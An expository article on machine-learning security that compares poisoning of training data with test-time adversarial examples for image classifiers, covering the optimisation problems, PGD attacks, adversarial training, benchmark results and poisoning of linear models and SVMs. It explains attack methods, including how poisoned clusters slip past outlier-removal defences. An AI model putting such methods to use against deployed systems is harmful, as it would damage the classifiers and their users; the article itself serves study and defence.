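# Robustness of neural network training to indiscriminate data poisoning, compared with test-time adversarial examples

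## Attacks on a trained model and attacks on its training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data to make a machine-learning model behave as the attacker wants. In another kind of attack, which many papers call evasion, the attacker acts after training, slightly altering an input, such as a photograph, so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called a test-time adversarial example.

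Image classifiers are easy to fool at test time, often with a change too small to see. Lowering a neural network's overall accuracy by adding bad images to its training data has proved much harder, at least for an attacker who controls only a few per cent of that data. This is a little surprising, because a network's behaviour comes almost entirely from its training data, which developers often scrape from the web or get from outside vendors.

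Concern about bad training data is older than modern neural networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) traces the formal definition of data poisoning to 2006 and the theory of learning from maliciously corrupted data to 1988. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a spam filter that keeps learning from the mail it receives. A company's competitor floods a user with spam that mentions the company's name, until the filter associates the name with spam and throws away the company's real messages.

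### How a classifier learns its weights

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for each of a fixed set of labels, and predicts the label with the highest score. The scores also depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A neural network can have many millions of them. A loss function ℓ(w; x, y) measures how badly a model with weights w does on an image x whose correct label is y. The loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

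Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over the training set D small:

$$\hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w} L(w; D), \qquad L(w; D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(w; x, y)$$

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. This gradient has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, computes the gradient on a small batch of images, moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many passes through the data. The same calculus also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's pixels, with the weights held fixed. A test-time attacker can use this second gradient, which ordinary training does not need.

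Developers judge a trained model by its test accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly in a test set not used in training. They often also hold back a validation set to check the model during training. Papers in this area very often use MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour pictures in ten classes.

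Training from scratch starts from random weights, while fine-tuning briefly continues training an already trained network on new data. The distinction matters when scoring a poisoning attack. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, craft their poison against one copy of a network, then train a new copy from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together and measure its test accuracy. The accuracy drop is the accuracy after clean training minus the accuracy after training with poison, in percentage points. Because the scored network is new, poison that exploits a quirk of the first copy's weights does not help the attacker.

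### The two optimisation problems

A test-time attacker has a finished model with weights ŵ, an image x and its correct label y. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the loss on this image as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell(\hat{w};\, x+\delta,\, y) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

The attacker may change each pixel by at most η, the perturbation bound. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for defended classifiers, uses a bound of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which is 8 steps on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 255. The bound is meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same. *RobustBench* measures the defender's success by robust accuracy, the fraction of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change.

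An indiscriminate poisoner, who wants to lower accuracy on ordinary test data as a whole, chooses a set P of poisoned training points. Write D for the clean training data and V for a clean validation set, which stands in for the test data that the attacker usually cannot see. The problem is then

$$\max_{P}\ L(\hat{w}(P);\, V) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \hat{w}(P) \in \arg\min_{w} L(w;\, D \cup P), \quad |P| \le \varepsilon\,|D|$$

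Here ε is the attacker's budget. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, because its constraint is itself an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the poison in the outer problem, and the victim trains on it in the inner one.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) puts both attacks into one framework, in which the attacker uses gradient ascent on an objective with respect to the points they control. At test time the pixels appear directly in the loss, so one backward pass through the network yields the gradient. Poisoning takes more work because the poisoned images affect the validation loss only by changing the weights. The attacker therefore has to work out how a small change to a pixel in a training image would change the weights that training produces.

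For simple models there is a formula. At the minimum of the training loss the gradient with respect to the weights is zero, and it must stay zero as the attacker moves a poisoned image p. Differentiating that condition and applying the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{p}\, L(\hat{w}; V) = -\big[\nabla_{p}\nabla_{w} L(\hat{w}; D\cup P)\big]\,\big[\nabla_{w}^{2} L(\hat{w}; D\cup P)\big]^{-1}\,\nabla_{w} L(\hat{w}; V)$$

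The rightmost factor is the direction in which a change of weights raises the validation loss. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it accounts for how far the weights move when pushed in each direction. The bracket on the left describes how a change in the poisoned image pushes on the weights.

The formula needs a well-behaved minimum, but a network has no single minimum to differentiate, since training runs that start from different random weights end in different places. The formula also uses the Hessian, which has one row and one column per weight, so a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. An attacker could instead treat the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiate through every step, but this is intractable for deep networks, according to *Witches' Brew* (2020),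 a paper on targeted attacks. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that early attacks had to solve the inner problem exactly and treats many later methods as heuristics for it. One approximation, back-gradient descent, replaces the full training run with a few gradient steps. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a later survey, dates its first use on neural networks to 2017.

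The difficulty is thus partly computational, but the inner minimisation also limits the attacker, however much computing power is available. A poisoner can only produce weights that training would settle on with all the clean data still included in the average loss, and the clean data favours weights that classify clean images well. A finished model has no such protection, because its weights are fixed while the attacker searches a small box of pixel values for a point where the model fails.

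Experiments can underestimate the damage that either kind of attack could do. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so Croce and colleagues run several strong attacks and report the accuracy that remains. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it. Similarly, the accuracy drop from the best known poisoning attack is only a lower bound on the most damage that poisoned points could do.

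### Where the two attackers stand differently

Apart from the inner minimisation itself, there are four asymmetries between the usual test-time attack and the usual indiscriminate poisoning attack.

One difference is the order of moves. The poisoner moves first, and the victim then trains on data that includes the poison. Lu, Kamath and Yu describe this as a Stackelberg game, an economics term for a contest in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. At test time the attacker moves last, against a model that has already been trained. The defender can still prepare by training on worst-case inputs, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) do in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

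The two kinds of attacker also differ in what they can know. Researchers usually test classifiers against adversarial examples in the white-box setting, where the attacker has the exact weights. A poisoner cannot have them, because the model has not been trained yet. At best, the poisoner knows the clean training data, the network's design and the training procedure, which is roughly what Lu, Kamath and Yu assume. With less information, either kind of attacker can train a surrogate model on similar data and hope that an attack on the surrogate also works on the real one. Demontis and colleagues consider such transfer much harder for indiscriminate poisoning than for poisoning with a few chosen targets.

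The two attacks also differ in how much data the attacker controls. Robust accuracy is measured on the assumption that the attacker may alter every test image, whereas an indiscriminate poisoner alters no test images and supplies only a small part of the training set.

Finally, the two kinds of attack have different aims, although experiments report both results as accuracy. A test-time attack on 10,000 test images is 10,000 separate attacks, each with its own perturbation that needs to cause only one wrong output. The poisoner makes one set of points, which has to produce one set of weights that does badly on average over images the attacker has never seen.

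### Kinds of poisoning

A given kind of poisoning can have some of these asymmetries without the others. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to degrade the model's performance on inputs in general. Some papers call it an availability attack, because it is meant to make the system useless to its legitimate users.

Targeted poisoning aims to cause errors on only one or a few test inputs, which the attacker chooses in advance. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, a classifier of dogs and parrots still works almost perfectly but labels one particular dog as a parrot. The attacker modifies only the training data, not the picture of that dog.

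A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears in the input. Cinà and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a poisoned classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow sticker on them. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the test-time input but, as *Witches' Brew* points out, does not need to know in advance which images to attack. A model with a backdoor or a targeted error can still score well on ordinary test data, so its owner may not notice the attack.

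Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker may do to the dataset, as well as in their aim. An attacker who adds points puts new items where a scraper will collect them, and all the clean items remain. Lu, Kamath and Yu study this case because they consider it more realistic than altering existing points. Altering points usually requires control of the victim's data. It makes more sense when the "attacker" owns the data, such as someone who perturbs their own photographs before publishing them so that nobody can train a useful model on them. Researchers call such data unlearnable examples. The perturbation bound η applies here too, now to training images, and the changes often cover the whole training set, which is impossible when the attacker only adds points to clean data.

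Poisoning attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. Label flipping, the crudest attack, gives wrong labels to unaltered images. Clean-label attacks change only the images, so a person checking the data has less to notice.

### Measuring the amount of poison

The poisoning ratio ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. The poisoned share λ is the fraction of all the training data that is poisoned, so λ = ε/(1+ε). If an attacker adds 1,500 poisoned images to the 50,000 clean training images in CIFAR-10, ε is 3% and λ is about 2.9%. The two measures are nearly equal when ε is small, but the gap widens as ε grows. At ε = 1, the attacker has added as many points as there are clean ones, and λ is 50%.

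Readers of the original papers may need to check what ε means in each one, because it is also the standard symbol for the size of a test-time perturbation, and papers on poisoning define it in different ways. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), a study of language models and corrupted text, defines ε as the poisoned share of the total data, mixing (1−ε) parts of clean data with ε parts of poison.

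| Source | Symbol in the source | Meaning | Symbol used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | ε | largest change to a pixel | η |
| Croce and colleagues | ε | largest change to a test input | η |
| Demontis and colleagues | ε | largest change to a test input | η |
| Demontis and colleagues | α | poisoned points per clean point | ε |
| Lu and colleagues | ε | poisoned points per clean point | ε |
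| Lu | ε with subscript d | poisoned points per clean point | ε |
| Halder and colleagues | ε | poison as a share of all training data | λ |

Even η is not safe. In Demontis and colleagues' algorithm it is the step size of the attacker's gradient climb.

### The gap between the two attacks

Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, the standard type for images, on MNIST and got 99.2% test accuracy. A simple one-step test-time attack reduced that to 6.4%. Lu and colleagues poisoned the training data of a similar small network on the same dataset, with ε at 3%, and reduced its accuracy from 99.13% to 98.02%.

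The comparison is rough. The test-time attack on MNIST could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white, nearly ten times the customary bound for CIFAR-10, so the changes were visible. Lu describes the loss of accuracy from poisoning neural networks as consistently lower than the attacker's budget. The MNIST result fits that description, but a larger network on CIFAR-10 lost 5.54 points at the same 3% budget. Still, the test-time attack lowered accuracy by about 93 points and poisoning by about 1, and matching the two set-ups more closely would not obviously close that gap.

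The figures don't show what causes the gap, because the two experiments differ in all four asymmetries at once. Lu asks whether indiscriminate attacks have so little effect because the problem is inherently difficult or because the available optimisation algorithms are not good enough, and either could explain a 1-point drop on MNIST.

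## Test-time perturbation of an image classifier

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. At the usual bound of η = 8/255, a test-time attacker may change each number by up to about 3% of its range. This is enough to reduce an undefended network's accuracy from nearly 95% to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues published the original discovery in 2014: changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate network misclassify an image. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described a very cheap way to find such changes, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then moves every pixel by the full η in whichever direction raises the loss:

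$$x' = x + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(\hat{w};\, x,\, y)\big)$$

This works perfectly if the loss rises linearly all the way to the edge of the permitted box. But a network's loss surface is curved, so the best direction at the original image may be poor farther out.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues dealt with the bending by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), runs as follows for an image x with correct label y:

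1. Start at a random point in the box, where every pixel is within η of its original value.
2. Run the network on the current image, compute the loss for label y, and work backwards through the network to get the gradient with respect to each pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the box: if a pixel has gone more than η from its original value, set it to the nearest permitted value. Also keep it between black and full brightness.
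5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection in step 4, each pass computes

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(\hat{w};\, x^{(t)},\, y)\big)\Big)$$

Despite its name, the attacker uses projected gradient descent to increase the loss. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, gives typical settings of 100 iterations with a step of 2/255. Four steps can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, and the attack uses the remaining iterations to search for a better combination of pixel changes. The whole search takes about 100 forward and backward passes per image, far less computation than training the network.

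Benchmarks now use AutoAttack, a stronger test than plain PGD. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robustly classified only if all of them fail. Three use gradients, but the fourth, Square Attack, does not, so a defence that merely makes gradients useless is less likely to get an inflated score, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out. RobustBench lists an undefended WideResNet-28-10, a wide convolutional network, with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images and 0.0% under attack at η = 8/255.

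### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows where this power could come from. Suppose its score for one class is the weighted sum w·x of the 3,072 inputs, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves each input by η against the sign of its weight. Every input then contributes in the same direction, and the total change has size

$$\eta \sum_{i=1}^{3072} |w_i| = \frac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96$$

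Now suppose that someone moves each input by the same amount but picks the signs with coin flips. Most of the contributions cancel. The expected change is zero, and its typical size is the standard deviation of the sum:

$$\eta \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i^2} = \frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017$$

The chosen signs have about 55 times the effect of the random ones, which is the square root of the number of inputs, 3,072. A colour image of the size commonly used with ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, has 150,528 inputs, so the ratio is about 388.

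Whether 0.96 is a large change depends on how much the score varies between images. If pixel values were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.16, so the attacker could move the score by six standard deviations. That figure is only a rough guide, because neighbouring pixels in real images tend to match. The equal weights also matter. With only 100 non-zero weights of equal size, the ratio would be 10, because the attacker would have only 100 useful inputs to change.

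The example also shows why random noise is a poor test of security. A classifier can tolerate noise well and still fail at a point in the same small box, because a random perturbation has almost no chance of aligning with thousands of weights at once.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The main defence is to train on the attacker's images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step method, and Mądry and colleagues turned it into a minimisation of the worst-case loss:

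$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\ \ell(w;\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

For each batch, the defender runs PGD against the current weights, keeps the correct labels on the perturbed images, and updates the weights to lower the loss on them. The defender has to rerun the attack for each batch because the weights have changed. With ten PGD steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

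Training with a one-step attack would save most of that computation, but it can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with the fast gradient sign method. At a perturbation bound of 4/255, the network had 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255, it had 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Training had lowered the loss at the points that one large step reaches but left it high elsewhere within the bound.

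Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the defended models on the RobustBench leaderboards with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design. The defended models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.52 points less accurate on ImageNet at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, the gap was 17.47 points, or 13.96 counting only exact design matches. About half the comparisons across the benchmark use a similar design because nobody has published a clean score for the exact one, so the CIFAR averages are approximate.

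The best recent models seem to lose much less clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 leader has 93.68% clean accuracy, about a point below the undefended network above. But its training data included 300 million synthetic images that the undefended network did not have, so the one-point difference probably understates how much clean accuracy is lost to the defense. Some methods improve both clean and robust accuracy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports gains in both from using an image generator's internal representations as an extra training signal.

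### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The leading CIFAR-10 entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first on the leaderboard. The entry for Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%, so several years of work have added about 30 percentage points.

*MeanSparse* (2024) starts from an already defended network and inserts operators that suppress small variations of its internal features around their means. Adding these operators to the leading network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. Evaluators then ran an attack that replaces the operators with a smoother approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. RobustBench ranks the model second based on the 73.10% figure.

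In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy. They used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and trained it for 10,000 passes over a mixture of real and synthetic images. Their robust accuracy is above the leaderboard's best of 73.71%, but it is self-reported, and they compare it with an older record of 71.07%. In smaller experiments, their smaller transformer's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% with only the real CIFAR-10 training images to 73.77% when synthetic images made up 90% of the mixture.

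| Model | Dataset and bound | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| *MeanSparse*, after the stronger attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Wu and colleagues, self-reported | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
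| *MeanSparse* | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure is the highest among the leaderboard models that Bunzel catalogued in July 2026. It is an AutoAttack score, and it may overstate the model's robustness, given what happened to the same method on CIFAR-10. A model outside that list may be more robust. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, claimed a gain of 11.4 points over the earlier ImageNet record by scaling up adversarial training. If that record was the 59.56% that *MeanSparse* started from, the result would be about 71%.

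A test-time attacker still lowers the accuracy of the best defended network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard by about 20 points, whereas Lu and colleagues' poisoning lowered the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network by less than 6 points.

### Competing explanations

Researchers agree that the attacks work but disagree about why trained networks are so sensitive in the first place.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to local linearity. They argued that a network behaves enough like a linear function inside the small box for the arithmetic of the linear example to apply. The success of one-step attacks supports this view. A single gradient step, which would be optimal against a truly linear model, fooled Mądry and colleagues' undefended MNIST network on over 90% of images. The failure of one-step adversarial training is evidence against linearity as a full explanation.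 Networks trained this way resist the one-step attack but still make errors on nearby images, which attacks with more steps can find. Linearity may therefore better explain why adversarial examples are easy to find than why they exist.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) looked instead at the position of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. For example, if each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), with one class at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), the boundary x₁ = 0 separates the classes and is a distance of 1 from each. The tilted boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 also separates them but passes within 0.1 of each. Both boundaries have the same test accuracy because the data never vary along x₂.

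Natural images seem to leave a lot of room for such tilting. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the natural images in one CIFAR-10 class vary along only 10 to 20 dimensions out of 3,072. It is harder to explain why training would produce a tilted boundary. In a linear model, one possible cause is the random starting weights. The gradient is zero along any direction in which every training image has a component of zero, so training doesn't change the weights along that direction.

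Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued for a third explanation, that in high-dimensional space even a small set of errors lies close to most points. Suppose inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and the classifier is wrong on 1% of them. At least half of all inputs then lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, whatever the shape of the error set, although a typical input is about 55 from the origin. This theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, but photographs occupy a much thinner region. The rise in robust accuracy from 0% to over 70% also shows that much of the vulnerability depends on training, not just on the dimension of the input. The argument also does not explain why the same perturbations fail to mislead people, who look at the same high-dimensional images.

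Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that the perturbations contain real information. In their account, images have faint patterns that predict the label on new images but that a change of size η can reverse, and ordinary training uses any pattern that predicts. To test this, they slightly changed images so that a network would assign them to a wrong class, then gave them that wrong label. A dog altered in this way might go into the new training set as a cat. A second network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images still classified ordinary test images far better than chance. It could only have learned that from the perturbations. (Feng, Cai and Zhou also used bounded changes as training data, in *Learning to Confuse* (2019), but to make the trained model fail.)

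This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial perturbations are more than accidents of one network's weights. It would also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, since the trained network can't rely on some patterns that are useful for classifying them. The experiment does not show that every adversarial perturbation works this way.

The newest of these accounts, from Salvatore and colleagues, compares the set of images that a network assigns to a class with the set that a person would. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all images to which it gives that class with probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient ascent until the probability passes the threshold. They then measure how many directions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio

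$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j v_j\big)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

where v_j is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If all the variance lies in one direction the ratio is 1, and if it is equal in all D directions the ratio is D.

For natural images in a CIFAR-10 class, the ratio was about 10. For the undefended WideResNet-28-10 it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so images that look like noise to a person fill almost the whole space and still count confidently as, say, cats. Their argument is that a set filling so much of the space must come close to every image. In a toy model where the set is a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional cube, the expected squared distance from a random point to its surface is approximately

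$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2$$

with R the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, which is the expected squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues find that the squared distance drops from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The toy model gets the direction right, but 50 is still well outside an attacker's reach: at η = 8/255, no permitted change has a squared length above about 3.

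They also tested the idea on 18 networks. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random noise lay further from them. Even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. A few samples began to look recognisably like dogs, deer and horses, but only in the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks.

The correlation is clear, but its cause is uncertain. Adversarial training pushes confident regions away from other images, so it could produce both the robustness and the lower dimension. The confidence threshold is also harder for defended networks to reach, since Salvatore and colleagues report that these networks assign only 60% to 70% confidence to test images they classify correctly. Finally, the samples start as uniform noise, which has nearly the maximum participation ratio. If a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, its samples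 will stay near that maximum, so the measured dimension partly reflects how close the manifold is to the starting noise.

Several of these accounts could be true together. For example, a network that adds up faint patterns across thousands of pixels would respond almost linearly to small changes, and its decision boundary could run close to natural images. Of the five, the non-robust features account has the most direct experimental support, because Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data and observed the effect. The evidence for the dimension account is mostly correlational so far.

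### Limits of the threat model

The scores above assume the attacker has the exact weights. Someone attacking a commercial classifier may only be able to submit images and read the answers, but hiding the weights is not much of a defence. AutoAttack reduced one defended network on RobustBench to 18.50% accuracy, and an evaluation that included 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%.

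Attackers can also craft a perturbation on one model and use it on another. In one RobustBench example, a network built on top of an earlier defended model had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adding perturbations crafted on the earlier model reduced that to 64.20%. The two models were closely related, so an attacker with an unrelated surrogate should expect a smaller drop. According to Ilyas and colleagues, perturbations can transfer because networks trained on similar data can learn the same faint patterns.

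Researchers use the small bound η for convenience, and a real attacker need not respect it. Defended networks do much worse under larger changes. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a smaller network with PGD training had 46.95% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would score 10%.

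Robustness also depends on how the size of a change is measured. An attacker might change a few pixels a lot, or limit the total change instead of the largest change to any pixel, and *Auto-ART* argues that testing under several such measures exposes failures that a single measure hides. Certificates, which are proofs that no permitted change can alter a prediction, also apply only to the stated kind of change. One verifiably trained network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, can certify larger networks.

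Finally, in all these tests the attacker can set the exact value of every pixel. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't do that, because the camera angle and the light alter the image before it reaches the classifier. But they can make the sticker as large and visible as they like.

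## Poisoning linear models

Poisoning attacks are easier to optimise against linear models than against neural networks. The usual training losses for linear models are convex, and adding a small penalty on large weights (regularisation) gives them a single minimum, so the attacker can often calculate how a poisoned point will move it. If poisoning still does little damage to a linear model on some dataset, a poorly optimised attack is less likely to be the reason than it would be for a neural network.

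### One bad point in a regression

The simplest example has one weight. Suppose a model predicts y = wx, and the training set has a hundred clean points, all at x = 1, y = 1. Least squares chooses the slope w with the smallest sum of squared errors, which is

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

On the clean data this gives 100/100 = 1. Now an attacker adds a single point at x = 10, y = −30:

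$$w = \frac{100 \times (1 \times 1) + 10 \times (-30)}{100 \times 1^2 + 10^2} = \frac{100 - 300}{200} = -1$$

The model now predicts −1 at x = 1, where all one hundred clean points have the value 1. The old slope fits the clean points perfectly but misses the poisoned point by 40, for a total squared error of 1,600. The new slope misses each clean point by 2 and the poisoned point by 20, for a total squared error of 400 + 400 = 800.

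The poisoned point has so much influence because it is far from the others along x, a property statisticians call leverage. It adds 10² = 100 to the denominator, as much as all the clean points together. Each unit the attacker subtracts from y lowers the slope by 10/200 = 0.05, so moving the point from y = 10, on the clean line, to y = −30 lowers the slope by 2.

Limits on where the attacker can put the point greatly reduce the damage. If x must be between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1, the attacker's best choice is x = 1, y = −1, which lowers the slope only to 99/101, or about 0.98.

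Without such limits, the attacker can do unlimited damage. At x = 10, the attacker can get any slope s by setting y = 20s − 10. For example, y = −2,010 gives a slope of −100. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad data that can push its result arbitrarily far. For least squares, one point is always enough, so the breakdown point approaches zero as the dataset grows.

Other estimators do better. One is the median of y/x over all points. The clean points all give 1 and the poisoned point gives −3, so the median is still 1. An attacker would need a hundred poisoned points to move it, which is a breakdown point of 50%. Minimising absolute errors instead of squared ones would resist the poisoned point at x = 10, but a single point at x = 1,000, y = −3,000 would have enough leverage to change the slope to −3.

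The breakdown point only describes how much bad data it takes to make an estimator's error unlimited. An estimator with a breakdown point of 50% can still give a somewhat different estimate when 3% of the data is bad. In image classification, pixel values have a fixed range and the error rate can't exceed 100%, so it is more useful to know how much the error rises at a given poisoning budget.

### The derivative for a support vector machine

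*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) worked out how to choose a poisoned point for a classifier. A linear support vector machine (SVM) gives an input x the score f(x) = w·x + b and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the score's sign. For a point with label y, the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is zero when y f(x) is at least 1 and grows linearly as y f(x) falls below 1.

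The trained weights are a sum over the training points:

$$w = \sum_j \alpha_j\, y_j\, x_j, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_j \le C$$

Here C is a fixed cap on the influence of any one point. Points that the model classifies correctly with y f(x) > 1 have α = 0 and no influence. Points with a positive loss have α = C. Margin points, for which y f(x) is exactly 1, have α between 0 and C.

Suppose the attacker moves one coordinate u of a poisoned point x_c by a tiny amount. As long as no training point changes group, each margin point must stay on the margin. A further optimality condition, that the sum of all α_j y_j is zero, must also continue to hold. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system for the response of the model:

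$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_S^\top \\ y_S & Q_{SS} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial b/\partial u \\ \partial \alpha_S/\partial u \end{bmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{Sc}/\partial u \end{bmatrix}$$

S stands for the margin points, and Q_ij = y_i y_j (x_i·x_j). Once the attacker has solved this system, the derivative of the weights follows from the sum for w:

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial u} = \sum_{j \in S} \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u}\, y_j\, x_j + \alpha_c\, y_c\, e_u$$

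where e_u is the unit vector along the coordinate that moved. This is the same reasoning as in the general formula for the poisoning gradient, but the matrix is far smaller than a network's Hessian. It has one row for each margin point and one more for b. The equations also show how an attack can stall. If the poisoned point drifts to where the model classifies it easily, α_c becomes zero and so does the derivative.

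Biggio and colleagues tested the method on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 and 1, with only 100 training images. They copied an image of a 7, labelled it as a 1, and changed its pixels in small steps to raise the loss on 500 validation images, updating the SVM after each step. In the runs they show, this one image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Before the pixel changes, the mislabelled image raised the error much less. By the end it looked more like a 1, because the bottom of the 7 had straightened.

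An increase of ten points or more is very large for a 1% poisoning ratio. But a hundred images is a tiny training set for a model with 784 pixel weights, and the results varied a lot between random samples. The attacker also knew the exact training data.

### Getting past outlier removal

A defender could try to remove suspicious points before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five detectors, each of which discarded the most anomalous 5% of each class. Two measured a point's distance from the centre of its class, one in every direction and the other only along the line between the two class centres. The other three discarded points with a high training loss, a large distance from their nearest neighbours, or a poor fit to the main directions in which the data varied.

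Their attacks put all the poison in two small clusters, one for each label. Each poisoned point then has many close neighbours, so the model is more likely to fit the whole cluster, which keeps the loss on those points low. Clustering also does not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class SVM or logistic regression, two distinct points repeated enough times can produce any weights that a more varied set of the same size can. The proof assumes that the permitted region for each class is convex and that a point can be repeated a fractional number of times.

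Clustering the poisoned points does not evade the two detectors based on class centres, because poisoning a few per cent of the data barely moves those centres. The attacker instead searches for the most damaging points within these detectors' limits.

One version of the attack avoids most of the bilevel problem by choosing the target parameters first, a bad setting of the weights that Koh and colleagues call decoy parameters. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients must cancel. The attacker therefore looks for two points whose gradients cancel the clean data's gradient at the target θ:

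$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta; D) + \varepsilon_+ \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x_+, +1) + \varepsilon_- \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x_-, -1) = 0, \qquad \varepsilon_+ + \varepsilon_- = \varepsilon$$

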